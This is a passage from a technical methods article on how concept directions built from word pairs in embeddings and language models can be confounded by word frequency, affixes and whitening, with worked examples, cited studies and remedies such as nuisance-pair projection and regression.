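The true pairs have the highest score only for inflection. For encyclopedic relations, shuffling the partners barely lowers the score, and unrelated pairs align better than the true ones. A high average cosine is therefore poor evidence that an embedding represents a relation like "capital of".

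Their second measure, the pairing consistency score (PCS), compares true pairs with shuffled ones directly. It uses the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine between two true pairs is higher than a randomly chosen cosine between two shuffled pairs. If the true cosines are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the shuffled ones are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the true cosine is higher in seven of the nine possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.78. The score averages this over 50 shuffled sets:

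$$\text{PCS} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{s=1}^{50}\text{AUC}(\text{true cosines},\ \text{cosines in shuffled set } s)$$

A score of 0.5 means that the true partners are no better than shuffled ones. Word2vec scored 0.85 on inflection and 0.68 on derivation, but only 0.56 on encyclopedic relations and 0.54 on lexical ones, so the regularity is slight for semantic relations. Fournier and colleagues conclude that the analogy test is flawed but that word embeddings do contain some of the regularities it was meant to detect.

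The new score, pairing consistency, also ranks embeddings differently from analogy accuracy. Numberbatch, which draws on a database of general knowledge, got only 36% of the inflection analogies right, compared with 69% for word2vec, but had the higher pairing consistency (0.92). GPT-2's input vectors scored 0.73 on derivation and 0.51, barely above chance, on both kinds of semantic relation.

### Differences between classes of words

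Shuffling the partners never changes the mean difference vector, but true pairs are still more consistent than shuffled ones because true partners have more in common. Suppose the difference between the average city and the average country has length 1, and each place adds a component of length 2 to both its country and its capital. Each pair also has a remainder of length 1, and all these components are at right angles to each other.

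In France/Paris, the French component cancels. The squared length of the difference vector is 1 + 1 = 2, and two such vectors have a cosine of 1/2. In France/London, the French and British components both remain, so the squared length is 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10. Two shuffled pairs from four different places have a cosine of only 1/10. Pairing consistency would be high, yet the matched and shuffled lists give exactly the same direction, from countries to cities.

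A direction that mismatched pairs reproduce therefore describes a difference between two classes of words. Whether this is a problem depends on the concept. The direction from countries to cities can make city names more likely, but it can't lead from France to Paris rather than London. Sex is a property of single words, so a researcher does want a direction from male words to female words, but that direction will also contain everything else that distinguishes the two classes. If the female words are rarer on average, shuffled pairs such as man/queen and king/woman preserve this difference, so high pairing consistency doesn't rule out a systematic confound.

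*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses two kinds of label shuffle as controls in word2vec and Gemma. Shuffling labels across the vocabulary tests whether it matters which words belong to a hierarchy, such as one of animals. Shuffling them within one hierarchy tests whether the arrangement of those words also matters.

Some methods do capture the relation between individual words. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) uses a fitted map to predict a concept's parent category from a model's internal states. In Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy was 0.84 with the correct parents and 0.018 when each concept was assigned another parent from the same relation. Most of this drop is automatic, since a method that finds the right parent 84% of the time can match a wrong one at most 16% of the time. The 0.84 is better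 evidence that the method captures the relation, as long as the relation has many possible parents.

### Nuisance-only pairs

A researcher can test whether a gender direction contains word frequency by building a second direction from pairs that differ in frequency but not in sex, such as common and rare synonyms, or two male words like son/nephew. For an English/French direction that may contain capitalization, the pairs would be English words with and without a capital, such as house/House. Wang and colleagues removed a principal component without checking what it represented, and Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the distinctive words in their stories. With nuisance-only pairs, the researcher chooses in advance which property to remove.

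Nuisance-only pairs do not exist for every confound. The suffix -ess marks female sex, so adding it to a noun for a person normally changes the sex too. Fort/fortress has a similar spelling change without a change of sex, but the ending of "fortress" is not the same suffix.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect the nuisance-only pairs and set some of them aside.
2. Average the difference vectors of the rest and rescale the result to length one. Call it u.
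3. Measure the cosine between u and the concept direction. Then reverse the order of the words in randomly chosen nuisance pairs, rebuild u, and repeat this many times to see what cosines arise by chance.
4. If the original cosine is larger than nearly all of these, subtract the overlap from the mean difference vector: d̄′ = d̄ − (d̄·u)u.
5. Test the new direction on held-out concept pairs and held-out nuisance pairs.

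Reversing the order in step 3 is a fairer comparison than drawing random directions because it keeps the same words and the same difference vectors up to sign. It needs at least six pairs to reach a p-value below 0.05. Five pairs allow 32 orders, but reversing all five only changes the sign of the cosine, so the cosine can take only 16 absolute values. The smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or about 0.06, compared with about 0.03 for six pairs.

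In the earlier worked example, the mean difference vector was (1, 0.4), where the first number is sex and the second is rarity, the confound. If the nuisance pairs differ only in rarity, u is (0, 1) and its cosine with the mean is 0.37. Projecting u out of the mean leaves (1, 0), the sex direction.

Suppose that among the held-out pairs, an ordinary gender pair has the difference vector (1, 0.4), boy/girl has (1, −0.1) because "girl" is slightly more common, and two male words of very different frequency have (0, 2). Their dot products with the original direction are 1.16, 0.96 and 0.80, so the pair of male words scores almost as high as boy/girl. Projecting out frequency changes these values to 1, 1 and 0. The 14% drop in agreement among ordinary gender pairs is a sign of success, because the confound had been inflating that agreement.

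### Impure nuisance pairs

Suppose the common words in the nuisance list are strongly male, like "man", and the rarer ones less so, like "chairman", which some people also use for women. The nuisance direction then reflects sex as well as rarity, and projecting it out removes part of the concept. The table shows the result for different values of sex per unit of rarity. A positive value means the rarer words are more female.

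| Sex in the nuisance direction | Its cosine with the gender direction | Sex left after projection | Rarity left | Cosine with true sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.81 | −0.24 | 0.96 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.56 | −0.34 | 0.86 |
| −0.3 | 0.09 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.96 |

Without projection, the direction's cosine with true sex is 0.93. Projection with an impurity of 0.3 improves the direction slightly, but tilts it toward common words instead of rare ones. With an impurity of 0.6, the direction is worse than it was without projection. In this example, projection helps only if the impurity is smaller than the confound being removed, which was 0.4.

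In the last row, the rarer words are more male, and the two contaminations almost cancel in the cosine. A researcher who got 0.09 might conclude that the gender direction contains hardly any frequency, when it contains as much as in the other rows. A cosine also can't show which direction contains the other's property. Word counts can help, because they show whether the female words in the gender list are rarer.

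An impurity unrelated to sex causes a different problem. The frequent/infrequent list from the LLaMA-2 experiment includes bad/terrible, a pair that also differs in intensity. If rarity and intensity were equally strong in that list, projection would remove only half of the rarity from the gender direction, leaving 0.2. It would also give the gender direction an intensity component of −0.2, where it previously had none.

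Held-out pairs from the same nuisance list will not reveal these problems. With an impurity of 0.3, a held-out nuisance pair has the difference vector (0.6, 2), and its dot product with the projected direction is zero, as it would be if the projection had worked. A pure pair, (0, 2), would give −0.48. A second kind of nuisance pair, such as common and rare male first names, is therefore a better test. Similarly, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares its measure of overlap between sets of directions with the value expected from geometry alone and with shuffled labels, but notes that a different recipe for building either set could change the result.

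Pairs with a very large frequency gap reduce both impurity and random error. Suppose there are ten nuisance pairs with random remainders of length 3. If the words in each pair differ by 1 in rarity, the estimated direction is noisy and projecting it out removes only about 53% of the confound, compared with about 97% if they differ by 5. The larger gap would also shrink a fixed impurity of 0.3 to 0.06 per unit of rarity. This assumes that the effect of frequency lies along a single direction and grows in proportion to the gap, which is plausible for unembedding vectors, given how well linear regression predicts log probability from them.

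### Removing word statistics from mathematical concepts

In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) removed a much broader nuisance, the vocabulary of whole texts. The study covers 201 mathematical concepts, such as groups and metric spaces. A concept's vector is a model's average internal state for texts about that concept, minus the average over all concepts. For comparison, Gangloff computed similar vectors from weighted counts of words and two-word phrases in the same texts.

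Texts about one mathematical structure scored higher on the vectors of closely related structures than on those of distant ones. But when Gangloff subtracted what the word statistics predicted, the scores no longer fell with distance. Word statistics also separated texts about a concept from other texts better than the model's states did, with an AUC of 0.98 compared with 0.72 to 0.79.

The result shows that the concept vectors add little information about how closely two structures are related beyond what the vocabulary already provides. Vocabulary is not necessarily a confound, though. Texts about related structures use similar words because the structures are related, so removing everything that words predict may also remove much of the concept, as removing an impure nuisance direction can.

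### Random concepts after whitening

After whitening, two directions may be nearly perpendicular whatever they represent, so a cosine near zero may not be evidence that they have nothing in common. This objection arose over *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which estimates a vector for a category such as "animal" from the whitened unembedding vectors of its words. It predicts that the animal vector is perpendicular to the difference between the mammal and animal vectors, because making a text more about animals should not favor mammals over birds. In Gemma-2B, it found cosines near zero for hundreds of nouns from the WordNet dictionary.

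In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) ran the same code on emotions and on categories filled with unrelated objects. They found similar patterns in both, and also when they replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones. To explain this, they first consider a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens, where whitening can make all token vectors exactly perpendicular, so that any invented hierarchy passes the test.

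For example, let a, b and c be perpendicular vectors of length one, and let the made-up category "blegg" contain all three. If its vector m is their average, then

$$m\cdot(a-m) = \tfrac{1}{3}-\tfrac{1}{3} = 0$$

so a member minus its category is perpendicular to the category, although the category means nothing. (The post adds the three vectors instead of averaging them, which gives −2, but this slip does not affect the argument.) Gemma-2B has far more tokens than its 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make them all perpendicular. But random vectors in that many dimensions have a typical cosine of only 1/√2048, or 0.02.

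In a reply to the critics, Kiho Park, the paper's first author, agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines but disputed the emotion result. The critics had not estimated a vector for joy in their plot. When Park did, the cosine between sadness and sadness minus joy was 0.68, which is far from perpendicular. But two unrelated vectors of equal length would give 0.71, so this number alone doesn't distinguish joy and sadness from random concepts. The cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness is more informative, because it is about ten times the typical value for random vectors and fits the theory that both contain a shared "emotion" component.

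One of the two controls added in the revised paper replaces the true parent category with a random one, and the cosine is then far from zero. Lee and colleagues point out that this result is trivial. If a child vector and a random parent vector are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between their difference and the parent is −0.71, so the cosine can be zero only if the parent vector overlaps with the child vector.

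The other control shuffles the unembedding vectors among the words. The cosines stayed near zero because, as in the "blegg" example, each child category's words are also among its parent's. The paper then estimated each category from its own random 70% of the words, which breaks this link. The real vectors still gave cosines near zero, but the shuffled ones did not.

This control convincingly answers the claim that the result is only geometry. With perpendicular tokens and a parent three times as large as the child, the cosine should be about −0.19 after the split, and the paper mentions −0.2. The real vectors can avoid this negative cosine only if animal words outside the parent's sample still resemble those inside it. The control therefore shows that words in a category share a component, which is weaker than the claim that a model arranges its concepts at right angles.

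Evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that child-minus-parent vectors are perpendicular to their parents at every layer. But if a parent's vector is the average of its children's vectors, the dot products of these differences with the parent average to zero whatever the words mean. Gangloff applied the hierarchy paper's estimator to mathematical concepts and did not find the predicted right angles. Many of these concepts have names that span several tokens, and their vectors came from texts, which may explain the difference.

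*Concepts Whisper* tested whether the specific axes used in whitening matter by aligning concept directions across languages in 17 models. Whitening with the real axes beat ordinary alignment in 50.3% of comparisons, and whitening with randomly rotated axes did so in 51.0%. This doesn't support the idea that the real axes have a special meaning. But neither version improved on ordinary alignment, so whitening may just not help with this task.

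These tests all concern categories or alignment across languages, but the same caution applies to word-pair directions. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening can make language directions nearly perpendicular, so they look at which pairs of directions still overlap. This works for finding relations between concepts, but ruling out a confound means interpreting a cosine near zero, which whitening may have caused.

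To check whether the test can detect a frequency confound, a researcher could add a known amount of the frequency direction to every gender difference vector, whiten the vectors and repeat the test. If the cosine stays near zero even with an added confound of 0.4, a cosine near zero for the original pairs does not show whether they contain a confound of that size.

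## Filtering pairs and enlarging the set

Researchers who suspect that their word pairs are confounded usually either collect more pairs or discard those that fit poorly with the rest. Adding pairs reduces random error in proportion to the square root of their number, but it does not reduce a confound that the pairs share. Discarding misfits can make the direction worse even though the remaining pairs agree better.

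### Averaging more pairs

The standard analogy formula takes its difference vector from a single example pair, which is risky with a pair like king/queen because Queen is also a band. In *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) averaged the difference vectors of 48 of the 50 pairs in each BATS relation and tested the average on the other two. They also introduced LRCos, the classifier-based method that scored well even when input words were allowed as answers.

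| Relations | Vectors | One pair | Average of 48 pairs | LRCos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | GloVe | 60% | 69% | 75% |
| Inflection | word2vec | 61% | 70% | 87% |
| Derivation | GloVe | 10% | 11% | 17% |
| Derivation | word2vec | 11% | 15% | 46% |
| Lexical | GloVe | 11% | 13% | 17% |
| Lexical | word2vec | 9% | 10% | 15% |
| Encyclopedic | GloVe | 32% | 45% | 41% |
| Encyclopedic | word2vec | 27% | 35% | 44% |

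Averaging helped in every group, so peculiarities of single pairs cause some of the errors. The classifier's largest gain was in derivation with word2vec. Drozd and colleagues suggest that words with the same suffix, such as -ness, form a coherent class that a classifier can learn, while the second words of synonym pairs do not.

To find out how many pairs are enough, Drozd and colleagues collected up to a thousand pairs of Russian noun forms and repeatedly drew random subsets of different sizes. On average, the accuracy of both methods leveled off at about 50 pairs. This fits the earlier worked example, where 46 pairs gave a cosine of 0.86 with the true concept and the limit was 0.93. As in the leave-one-out test, though, the held-out pairs came from the same list, so a shared confound would have raised the accuracy.

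The pairs researchers add are often worse than the ones they started with, because the obvious pairs come first and later ones tend to be rarer words or variants of words already in the list. For example, a list of eight soft/hard pairs from *The Geometry of Culture* includes softer/harder and softest/hardest. Suppose soft/hard and these two variants have the same random remainder, while the other five pairs have independent ones. The eight pairs then average out random error only as well as 4.6 independent pairs would. Dropping the two variants would leave six independent pairs and give a more accurate direction.

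### Keeping the pairs that agree

A common filter scores each pair by how closely its difference vector aligns with the mean, then discards the lowest-scoring pairs. This is circular, because the mean already contains the confound. Suppose every difference vector has a component of length 1 along the concept, and half also have a component of length 0.8 along a confound at right angles to it. The clean vectors are (1, 0), the contaminated ones are (1, 0.8), and the mean is (1, 0.4). The contaminated vectors have a cosine of 0.96 with the mean, compared with 0.93 for the clean ones, so keeping the top-scoring half keeps only contaminated pairs.

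| | Full list | Best half |
|---|---|---|
| Confound in the mean | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Cosine of the mean with the concept | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Average cosine between pairs | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The result depends on how many pairs have the confound. If it has length t, the contaminated pairs agree better with the mean when their share of the list is greater than

$$\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{1+t^2}}$$

For t = 0.8, this is 44%. If only a fifth of the pairs had the confound, the filter would discard them as intended.

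Real difference vectors also have random remainders, which make the problem much worse. With remainders of length 3, as in the earlier worked example, the threshold falls from 44% to about 5%. The remainders make all the difference vectors nearly equal in length, so the length that the confound adds no longer lowers a contaminated pair's cosine much. A filter based on projections, like those in the leave-one-out test of Park and colleagues, has no such threshold, because contaminated pairs score higher whatever their share of the list. In this example, the inner product with the mean is 1.32 for a contaminated pair and 1 for a clean one.

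In a 2023 paper on building better axes from word pairs, Andrei Boutyline and Ethan Johnston studied a score of this kind, PairDir, which measures how parallel the difference vectors in a list are. text2map's *Juxtaposing “Anchor” Terms*, a tutorial for a text analysis package, describes their method and repeats part of it. Boutyline and Johnston report that PairDir predicts the accuracy of an axis better than other measures of reliability do. A low score is therefore a good reason to suspect a list, but selecting pairs to raise the score may not raise the accuracy, because selection can favor pairs that agree for the wrong reason.

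For the soft/hard list, the average score in word2vec vectors trained on Google News was 0.17. The three highest-scoring pairs were soft/hard (0.30), softest/hardest (0.26) and softer/harder (0.23). These pairs presumably agree partly because they are forms of the same two words, and "hard" and "harder" can both mean "difficult". Keeping only these three would therefore produce a direction based on one pair in three forms.

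The lowest score was −0.004, for delicate/dense. To find a replacement for "delicate", Boutyline and Johnston tried roughly 100,000 words in its place, then picked by hand from the 100 with the highest scores. Someone reading the candidates should notice absurd pairs, but is unlikely to notice a difference in word frequency that the new pair shares with the rest of the list.

The tutorial tries a smaller search, pairing "dense" with 100 random words and adding each pair to the original eight. The best-scoring pair was vomitous/dense, at 0.057. This score may be an artifact, because delicate/dense was still in the list. Two difference vectors that share a word have a cosine of about 0.5 even if the other words are unrelated. If a pair's score is its average cosine with the other eight, the shared word alone would contribute 0.5/8, or about 0.06.

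Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, borrowed a different measure of agreement from psychology. They treated 23 gender pairs like the questions of a personality test and calculated Cronbach's alpha, which rises when different pairs give similar scores to the same words. If all pairs have equal variance and their scores have an average correlation of r, alpha for n pairs is

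$$\alpha = \frac{n\,r}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

With r = 0.3, alpha is 0.68 for five pairs and 0.91 for 23. Enlarging a list therefore raises alpha even if the new pairs are no better than the old ones, and a shared confound raises it further by increasing r. Du and colleagues say that reliability, meaning consistent results, is only one part of measurement quality. They also found that most gender scores were stable when they retrained the word vectors from different random starting points, but a score that reflected word frequency could be just as stable.

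A more recent measure has a similar limitation. In *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* (2026), Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues simulate documents in which random words gradually replace the listed ones, and measure how steadily the documents' similarity to the direction declines. The direction and the documents come from the same words, so any confound in the list affects both. The separate checks against dictionaries compiled by experts and by crowds are better evidence that a list measures the right concept.

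### Filters that do not use the vectors

Selecting pairs by word counts, spelling or human judgments avoids this circularity, but it can shorten the list a lot. In the earlier worked example, the confound had length 0.4 and the random remainders had length 3. If a filter removes the confound completely and leaves m of the original n pairs, the cosine with the true concept improves only if

$$\frac{9}{m} < 0.16 + \frac{9}{n}$$

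| Pairs before filtering | Clean pairs needed for an improvement |
|---|---|
| 11 | 10 |
| 46 | 26 |
| 200 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 54 |
| unlimited | 57 |

A list of 11 can spare only one pair, but 57 clean pairs are better than any number of contaminated ones. The cosine may still understate the benefit of filtering. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the average remainder of 11 pairs has length 0.9, but only about 0.014 of that lies along any particular axis if the remainder has no preferred direction. A frequency confound of 0.4 lies entirely along one axis, where it can affect every rare token. Someone who wants to avoid a particular side effect may therefore accept a noisier direction.

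**Frequency matching.** Of the six gender pairs whose Wikipedia counts appeared earlier, only boy/girl has words that differ in frequency by less than a factor of 1.25, so requiring this of every pair would leave only that one. But the mean depends only on the average gap, so the gaps only need to cancel across the list. In man/woman, boy/girl and male/female, the male word is on average 1.02 times as common as the female one. Using these three keeps half the pairs but removes the pronoun pair and all the family pairs. The new list therefore no longer represents family roles, which the researcher may consider part of gender.

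One possible filter excludes pairs in which one word is the other with a prefix or suffix added. In the text2map package's list of 11 purity pairs, this would remove six, including pure/impure and stainless/stain. The remaining pairs are clean/dirty, immaculate/filthy, purity/dirt, fresh/stale and sanitation/stain, which are mostly about physical cleanliness, so a researcher interested in moral purity would lose the best pairs. It might be better to keep all six and balance the affixes. Four of them have the prefix on the impure side, while untainted/tainted and stainless/stain have the affix on the pure side, so two more pairs like untainted/tainted would even out the numbers. This would cancel only what the affixes have in common, such as greater length or rarity.

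Human raters can judge connotations that word counts miss, such as the contempt in "spinster". A researcher could ask them to rate words for both the intended concept and the suspected confounds, then keep the pairs that differ only in the concept. This takes a lot of work. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, used a survey in which 1,750 people rated 360 words on 40 scales, with an average of 24 ratings per word and scale, or roughly 350,000 in total. They had to drop 59 words that were not single tokens. They also excluded 12 scales, in some cases because there were too few pairs of opposites, as for deserving/undeserving.

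Matching pairs on ratings can also change the concept. People tend to describe soft things as kind, so requiring the words in every soft/hard pair to be equally kind would leave an unusual set of pairs. Kozlowski and colleagues found a similar problem when they whitened the token vectors of Gemma 3 models. The correlation between the words' positions and people's ratings fell by about 20% on average, which they attribute to losing overlaps between concepts that also appear in people's judgments.

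Ratings can also replace the word pairs altogether. *Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity* (2025) fits directions in GloVe so that they rank words as people do. These directions predicted ratings of objects better than directions from hand-picked words. However, like a trained probe, a fitted direction can predict danger from rarity if the words that people rate as dangerous also happen to be rare.

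The safest use of ratings may be to test a direction on words that were not used to build it. Stoltz, Taylor and Dudley (2024) did this for the five senses in *A Tool Kit for Relation Induction in Text Analysis*. They built each direction from four to six words for one sense, contrasted with words for the others. For each sense, they then took the 80 words people had rated highest, excluding those used to build the direction. Between 84.5% and 100% of these words were among the 30% of the vocabulary closest to the direction. The test is lenient, because a random word would pass 30% of the time. Comparing high-rated and low-rated words of equal frequency would be stricter, and would also show whether frequency contributes to the result.

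### Adjusting for the frequency gap

Regression makes it possible to keep all the pairs and estimate the difference vector that a pair of equally common words would have. Let g_i be the natural logarithm of how many times rarer the second word of pair i is than the first. The model is

$$d_i = c + g_i f + r_i$$

where f is the effect of one unit of rarity and c, the intercept, is the concept direction at equal frequency. Least squares gives

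$$\hat f = \frac{\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)(d_i-\bar d)}{\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)^2}, \qquad \hat c = \bar d - \bar g\,\hat f$$

Suppose three pairs have rarity gaps of 0, 1 and 2 and difference vectors of (1, 0), (1, 0.4) and (1, 0.8). The mean vector is (1, 0.4), the average gap is 1, and the estimated effect of rarity is (0, 0.4) per unit of gap. Subtracting this effect once from the mean leaves (1, 0), the concept direction without the effect of rarity.

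Regression increases random error. If the gaps have mean ḡ and standard deviation s, the variance of the intercept is 1 + ḡ²/s² times that of the plain mean. For the six Wikipedia pairs, the mean gap is 0.39 and the standard deviation is 0.54, so the variance is about 1.5 times as large. This is about the same as using the plain mean with four pairs instead of six, so regression adds less random error here than even the looser form of frequency matching.

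Regression works poorly when all the gaps are similar and far from zero. If French words are on average 4.5 units rarer than their English translations, with a standard deviation of 1, the adjustment makes the variance of the estimate 21 times as large, so 46 pairs give about the same precision as two pairs without it. If every pair has exactly the same gap, the formula for f divides zero by zero, because any division of the mean between c and f fits the data equally well. The researcher would then need to estimate f from nuisance-only pairs, multiply it by ḡ, and subtract the result from the mean.

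A constant confound other than frequency is harder to notice because the regression still runs normally. If the second word of every pair ends in -ess, the suffix adds the same vector to every difference vector, and that vector stays entirely in the intercept. Regression can also remove too much if the rarer female words are also the more strongly feminine ones. In that case, f will include some of the concept, and subtracting ḡf will shorten the concept vector.

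### Reporting the pair list

Du and colleagues repeat Antoniak and Mimno's advice that researchers should document their choice of pairs. For a concept direction, a useful record would include:

- every pair considered, including the discarded ones, with the reason for discarding each
- the exact form of each word, including capitals, leading spaces and the number of tokens
- the frequency gap of each pair, with the mean and standard deviation for the list, and the source of the counts
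- the number of pairs that share a prefix, a suffix or a word with another pair
- whether any filter used the word vectors, and how well the pairs agreed before and after filtering
- results on the discarded pairs and on rated words outside the list

If the direction is for steering, the paper should also report measured side effects, because the evidence is mixed on whether cosines with other directions predict them. Kozlowski and colleagues moved the input vectors of single words along one direction, such as beautiful/ugly, and asked the model whether it associated the word more with "kind" or "cruel". The side effects grew with the cosine between the two directions. But Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found a much weaker relationship when they steered the internal states of three models and scored whole answers for 67 behaviors. Cosine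 similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several similar measures explained 23%.

A low cosine between a male/female vector and a frequency direction is not enough to rule out a frequency confound, partly because cosine is symmetric and the side effects of steering can be asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A paper that uses a male/female vector should therefore also report how steering with it affects common and rare words without a gender.
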